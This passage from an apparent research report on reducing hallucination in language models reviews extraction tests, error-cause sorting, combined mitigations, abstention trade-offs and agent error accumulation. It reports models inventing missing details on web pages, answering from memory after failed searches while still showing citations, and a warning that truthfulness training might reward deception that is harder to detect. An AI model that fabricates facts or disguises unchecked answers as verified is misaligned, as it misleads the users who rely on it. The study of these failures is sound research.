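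Models have more trouble with pages that contain a plausible wrong answer. *Calling the AI bluff*, a September 2026 test by the AI-agent marketplace Earn Honest Dollar, asked 16 models to extract details from web pages that lacked them but showed something similar. For example, one page gave an old price but no current one, and another named a fact-checker but no author. The models made up 70.7% of the missing details. When the prompt told them to leave such fields empty and not to guess, they made up 20.2%. The best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, made up 14 details across 36 pages without this instruction and one with it.

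This is a large gain from two sentences of instructions, though the test was small and ran only once per model. The scores cover only pages where the detail was missing, so they don't show whether the models also left out details that were there. Firecrawl, a specialised commercial extraction service, invented 24 of 36 missing details even with the instructions.

The search tool can also fail. If the model then answers from memory, its error rate is probably closer to its rate without search, which for Opus on research questions is 84%, compared with 30% with search. The user might not notice, because an answer from memory can also contain citations. A safer system would report the failed search and either decline to answer or mark the answer as unchecked.

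The checker has the same problem when a cited page blocks automated access or fails to load. HalluHard left out Gemini with web search because its checker couldn't open the links Gemini returned. It also doesn't count a claim as a hallucination when the cited page can't be reached, which is reasonable when grading a model that isn't responsible for the fault. In a product, that rule would pass any claim that cites an unreachable page. The system needs a third verdict, "not verified", and should treat claims with that verdict differently from claims that passed.

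## Building a research programme from several methods

Each method works on some errors and leaves others untouched, so before combining methods, a developer needs to know how many errors of each kind the model makes. A sensible programme would have four steps:

1. Sort a sample of the model's errors by cause.
2. Choose a method for each cause.
3. Test the methods alone and in combination, at equal coverage.
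4. Repeat the tests on long answers, conversations and agents.

### Sorting errors by cause

A developer can sort most wrong answers with four checks:

1. Did the model have a source that contained the right answer? If so, it misread the source.
2. If it answered from memory, does the same false claim appear in the training data? If so, the cause is probably false data.
3. If not, can the model supply the fact after reading the text it probably learned it from? If it can, the error is a recall failure. If it can't, the knowledge is missing.
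4. Does the model abstain when the developer repeats the question and states a penalty for errors? If so, it was also guessing because guesses usually pay.

The last check adds a second label to an error instead of creating a fifth group, because a model that guesses has also failed to learn or recall something.

The storage test in step 3 comes from Calderon and colleagues, who say testing a leading model on all 2,150 of their facts costs about $500, or 23 cents per fact. They wrote the questions with an automated pipeline that may also work on other collections of text. Searching the training data is harder for outsiders, because few developers publish it.

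Many errors have more than one cause. For example, a model that never learned a date may find a page with the wrong one and repeat it. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses patterns of failure to choose a remedy, without claiming to find a single definite cause for each error. Counts of errors by cause are therefore estimates, and it would help to have two people sort the same sample of errors by cause and report how often they agree.

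Systems that search need a further distinction, between a failed search and a poor response to it. *The RAT* (2026) separates the two in 27 retrieval setups. Let r be the probability that the search finds what the model needs. After a successful search, the model abstains with probability a₊, and its answers are right with probability t₊. After a failed search, the probabilities are a₋ and t₋. The error rate is then

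r(1 − a₊)(1 − t₊) + (1 − r)(1 − a₋)(1 − t₋).

With invented values of r = 80%, a₊ = 5%, t₊ = 90%, a₋ = 50% and t₋ = 20%, the system gets 15.6% of questions wrong and 70.4% right. If better search raises r to 90%, it gets 12.6% wrong and 78.0% right. If better abstention raises a₋ to 90% instead, errors fall further, to 9.2%, but right answers also fall, to 68.8%. In *The RAT*, differences between models came largely from when they abstained.

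### A worked example

Suppose a model makes 1,000 errors on a large test. The figures in this example are invented, and real proportions would depend on the model and the subject.

| Cause | Errors | Method | Share removed | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False data | 100 | Cleaning | 80% | 20 |
| Missing knowledge | 250 | Abstention | 70% | 75 |
| Failed recall | 450 | Better recall | 50% | 225 |
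| Misread source | 200 | Source checks | 50% | 100 |
| Total | 1,000 | | | 420 |

Cleaning alone removes most of the errors it targets but still leaves 920 errors overall. Better recall alone removes only half of the errors it targets, but it leaves 775 because it targets a larger group. All four methods together leave 420.

The methods differ in what replaces the errors, which the total doesn't show. Better recall turns 225 errors into right answers, while abstention turns 175 into refusals. Cleaning removes a falsehood without necessarily supplying the truth, so the model could replace some of the 80 errors that cleaning prevents with wrong guesses.

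Abstention training also suppresses some right answers. If the model originally gave 2,000 right answers and the training suppresses 10% of them, it loses 200. Abstention training alone would then fail a test at equal coverage, but it would pass if combined with better recall that adds 225 right answers.

To make that comparison, a developer can have each version of the model attach a confidence score to its answers. The developer then sets a cut-off for each version so that all give the same number of right answers, and counts the errors.

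Testing every combination of four methods takes 16 versions of the model, and ten methods would take 1,024. A smaller design tests the original model, each method alone, all the methods together, and all the methods with each one left out in turn. That takes 10 versions for four methods and 22 for ten, though it can miss interactions between particular pairs.

### Methods that catch the same errors

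The example assumes that each method works on a separate group of errors. If two source checks each catch half of the 200 misread sources, they could leave between 0 and 100 errors, depending on how many of the same errors they both catch.

*InEx* (2025) reports results for every combination of three methods on LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images. One method has the model examine its own reasoning, and the other two check its answer using text or images. The table gives scores on POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if particular objects are in a picture, and VizWiz, a set of questions blind people asked about their own photographs.

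| Methods | POPE | VizWiz |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.8 | 50.0 |
| Self-examination | 86.4 | 51.3 |
| Text check | 83.2 | 45.9 |
| Image check | 85.2 | 49.7 |
| Self-examination and image check | 87.8 | 52.3 |
| All three | 88.7 | 53.8 |

The separate gains on POPE add up to 15.3 points, but the three methods together gained only 8.9. On VizWiz, the text check lowered the score when used alone but raised it by 1.5 points when added to the other two methods. A developer who tested the methods only one at a time would have overestimated the combined gain on POPE and probably discarded the text check because of its VizWiz result.

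*Post-Generation Verification Dominates Retrieval Optimization* (Chong, 2026) reports the most systematic test of a text-based system. The system answered 24 questions about five long public documents, including the EU's AI Act. Chong tested all 16 combinations of four features with two models. Three features improve the search by adding neighbouring passages, splitting the question into smaller ones, or using the table of contents to find whole sections. The fourth, a completeness check, lists the parts of the question, looks for each in the answer, and searches again if any are missing.

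| Features | Quality (1–5) | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.60 | 78 |
| Three search features | 4.11 | 103 |
| Completeness check | 4.31 | 169 |
| Completeness check and question splitting | 4.04 | 238 |
| All four | 4.35 | 175 |

The completeness check alone did better than the three search features together, and adding those features to the check made almost no difference. Using the table of contents raised quality by 0.30 points without the check but by only about 0.06 with it, which suggests that the two fill some of the same gaps. Chong treats this overlap as tentative because it was the only one of 11 interactions to stand out, which could be due to chance.

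These scores average accuracy, completeness and usefulness, so they do not measure hallucination. The check improved completeness by 0.47 points and accuracy by 0.25. It also searches again when it finds a gap, so the improvement cannot be credited to checking alone.

Chong's study also shows how mistakes in an answer key can mislead a developer about causes. A second annotator found that the key had the wrong page numbers for four of the five documents. When scored against the corrected key, the table-of-contents feature had found relevant pages for 15 of the 24 questions, not 5, and Chong withdrew a conclusion about when the feature helps.

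### Methods that undo one another

More searching can make a model less likely to abstain when it can't answer a question. Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026), in *DeclineCraft*, tested 27 models on questions about the video game Minecraft. For 700 questions, the answer was in a collection of wiki pages from March 2025. The other 300 concerned features that appeared in the wiki only later, such as copper horse armor. The researchers ran some models with and without step-by-step reasoning, which gave 40 configurations. The table shows averages across all 40.

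| Setup | Correct abstention on unanswerable questions | Accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 17.1% | 24.3% |
| One search | 56.4% | 68.5% |
| Up to two further searches | 46.4% | 69.3% |

The first search improved both accuracy and correct abstention by a wide margin. Further searches reduced correct abstention by 10 points and added less than one point of accuracy. In one case, GPT-OSS 120B correctly abstained on a question about a creature called the Sulfur Cube, but after searching again, it found a passage about Magma Cubes and used that to answer. The experiment can't separate the effect of searching again from the effect of having more text to read.

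Reasoning can also conflict with abstention. It helps models recall stored facts, but Thakur and colleagues found that without search it lowered correct abstention in 8 of the 13 models they tested with reasoning on and off, and raised it in none. In many of these lost abstentions, the models instead claimed that the unfamiliar item did not exist. The finding changes if such denials count as abstentions. The researchers also didn't tell the models that the game might have changed since their training.

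Some methods may make others more effective. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) found that retrieval turned many errors that a model made under every wording of a question into errors that varied with the wording. The study treats this as added instability, and it is for a user who asks only once. But a consistency check can catch errors that vary, so it might work better with retrieval than without it.

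### Fewer errors or more refusals

A combination of methods can also appear to work because the system answers fewer questions. In the worked example, suppose abstention training makes the model decline 70% of the questions where recall fails, as well as 70% of those where knowledge is missing. That would leave only 135 recall errors, instead of 450, for better recall to reduce. The total would fall to about 260 errors, which looks better than 420, but improving recall would add about 68 right answers instead of 225.

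Thakur and colleagues saw this trade-off in three small models that other researchers had fine-tuned to abstain. Training raised one model's correct abstention rate from 35.7% to 89.3%, but the model then attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions. All three were on or near the best trade-off that ordinary models had achieved, so the training mostly made them more cautious rather than better at judging when to answer.

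Retrieval can have the same effect. In *MuninAI* (2026), adding five retrieved abstracts to each question raised abstention from 22.6% to 74.9% in one Qwen model and from 4.0% to 49.8% in another. When the relevant document wasn't among the five, the models often declined to answer instead of using what they had learned in training, and both did worse than without retrieval. In *Sufficient Context* (2024), retrieval instead lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate from 84.1% to 52%. Some of that drop is desirable because retrieval supplied answers the model lacked, but models in that study also often answered wrongly when the retrieved text was insufficient.

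Adding a second safeguard may achieve little if the first already works. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) combined an instruction to abstain with a mechanism for enforcing abstention. On a 50-question test, the instruction alone eliminated hallucination in two older OpenAI models, and in a third the combination reduced it only from 6% to 4%. The instruction's main fault also remained in the combined system, where the first two models still declined 10% of the questions they could have answered.

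Returns also diminish within a single training method. *Do I Really Know?* (2026) trained models to verify their own answers, and got the best results when it also excluded some stages of the training examples from the loss. More kinds of verification seemed to add redundancy and noise.

### From short questions to agents

A combination of methods that works on short questions may fail on more realistic tasks. Thakur and colleagues placed each Minecraft question in a short story about what the player was doing. Removing the story raised correct abstention in all ten models they tried, so a test using only the questions would have overstated how often the models abstain correctly in the more realistic setting.

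The best method may also change with the task. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) found that every model made up fewer packages for the programming language Rust when it revised its own code. Retrieval had a smaller and less consistent benefit, and neither method solved the problem. Chong found that splitting questions into smaller ones helped with some types of question but tended to worsen results on the type designed to need splitting.

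Errors can also accumulate over a conversation or an agent's run. If an agent takes 20 steps and each has an independent 2% chance of introducing a false claim, about a third of its runs will contain at least one. A person may notice when an assistant wrongly denies that a new law exists, but an agent that receives the denial from another program may act on it. Tests of agents should therefore count the completed tasks affected by a false claim, as well as false claims per answer.

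### What published agendas ask for

Calls for a broad effort began before ChatGPT. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt et al., 2021) proposed that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", meaning statements that systems of the time should have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false. One kind of institution would rule on disputed statements, and another would certify whole systems. Companies could set these up, or governments could require them by law. The paper also proposed that developers filter training data for truth, retrieve facts from trusted sources and use reinforcement learning from human feedback.

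This standard has the advantage that it can become stricter as methods improve. It also fits a programme that sorts errors by cause. A false claim about a fact the model never learned would still be negligent if the model could have detected that it was guessing. The main danger, which Evans and colleagues acknowledge, is that political interests could take over the institutions and use them for censorship or propaganda.

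Recent surveys are aimed more at researchers than at regulators. Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, call for coordinated methods at the data, training and answering stages, and for benchmarks that trace errors from one stage to the next. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, also conclude that no single method is enough, and call for hybrid methods, standard evaluation, more efficient detectors and more work on languages with little training data. Brunello prioritises research on how models work internally.

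The surveys make a plausible case for combining methods, but they base it mostly on the weaknesses of each method rather than on controlled tests of combinations. Alansari and Luqman note that differences between benchmarks make direct comparison difficult. *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) takes the more modest view that hallucination can realistically be reduced but not completely removed.

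The *International AI Safety Report 2026* was written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It makes no specific policy recommendations, as Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities Risks and Safeguards* points out, and leaves decisions to governments, so it is not an agenda in the same sense. According to the AAP press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, hallucinations have become less common. In its discussion of manipulation, the report warns that training models to be truthful requires developers to define truth and can accidentally reward deception that is harder to detect.

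Developers would do much of the practical work, because they can search their training data and retrain their models. Organisations that run leaderboards would have to adopt open rubrics or other scoring that penalises errors. Research funders could pay for independent tests of combinations of methods on open models with public training data, because outsiders can carry out all four sorting checks on these models.

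### The case for one strong lever

If one method can achieve most of the reduction in hallucination, a broad programme could leave it with too little money and attention. Better rewards are the strongest candidate. When the smaller Llama model answered from memory, TruthRL, which scores abstention above a wrong answer, cut its wrong answers by 61% with little loss of right ones. In the invented example, four methods together removed 58%.

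A reward can achieve this because it applies to every question, whatever the cause of the error. A method aimed at one cause can at most remove the errors from that cause. Even perfect recall would leave 550 of the 1,000 errors in the example, so other methods are worth pursuing too, even though recall failures make up a large share of errors in leading models.

Among the 20 open models that Thakur and colleagues compared, larger ones answered more accurately, with a correlation of 0.60, but neither size nor release date was significantly associated with correct abstention. A sample of 20 could miss a moderate effect, but Kirichenko and colleagues also found that abstention does not improve with scale. Larger models seem to need to abstain less often because they know more, but they don't seem to get better at recognising when they should abstain.

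The reward's main limitation is that it mostly replaced errors with refusals. That may be enough for someone who mainly wants to avoid falsehoods, but people who need the answers would still want better recall and search.

Several results would help to decide between one lever and many:

- **Leaving out one method at a time.** If a system with only the best method makes about as many errors as the full system at equal coverage, the other methods aren't worth their cost. If removing any of several methods clearly raises the error rate, the broad programme is justified.
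- **Sorting errors from real use.** One dominant cause across law, medicine and programming would favour concentrating on it. Different causes in different fields would favour a range of methods.
- **Comparing successive models.** Scale would look stronger if larger models trained with the same data and rewards made fewer errors of every kind at equal coverage.
- **Testing transfer.** A reward learned on short questions would be a much stronger lever if it also reduced errors in long answers, conversations and agents without making them less informative.

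Until such results exist, developers can reasonably start with a reward that penalizes errors and a check against sources, then add other methods only when they reduce errors further at equal coverage. The first two already work against several causes of hallucination, and developers can test them without a complete theory of why models hallucinate.
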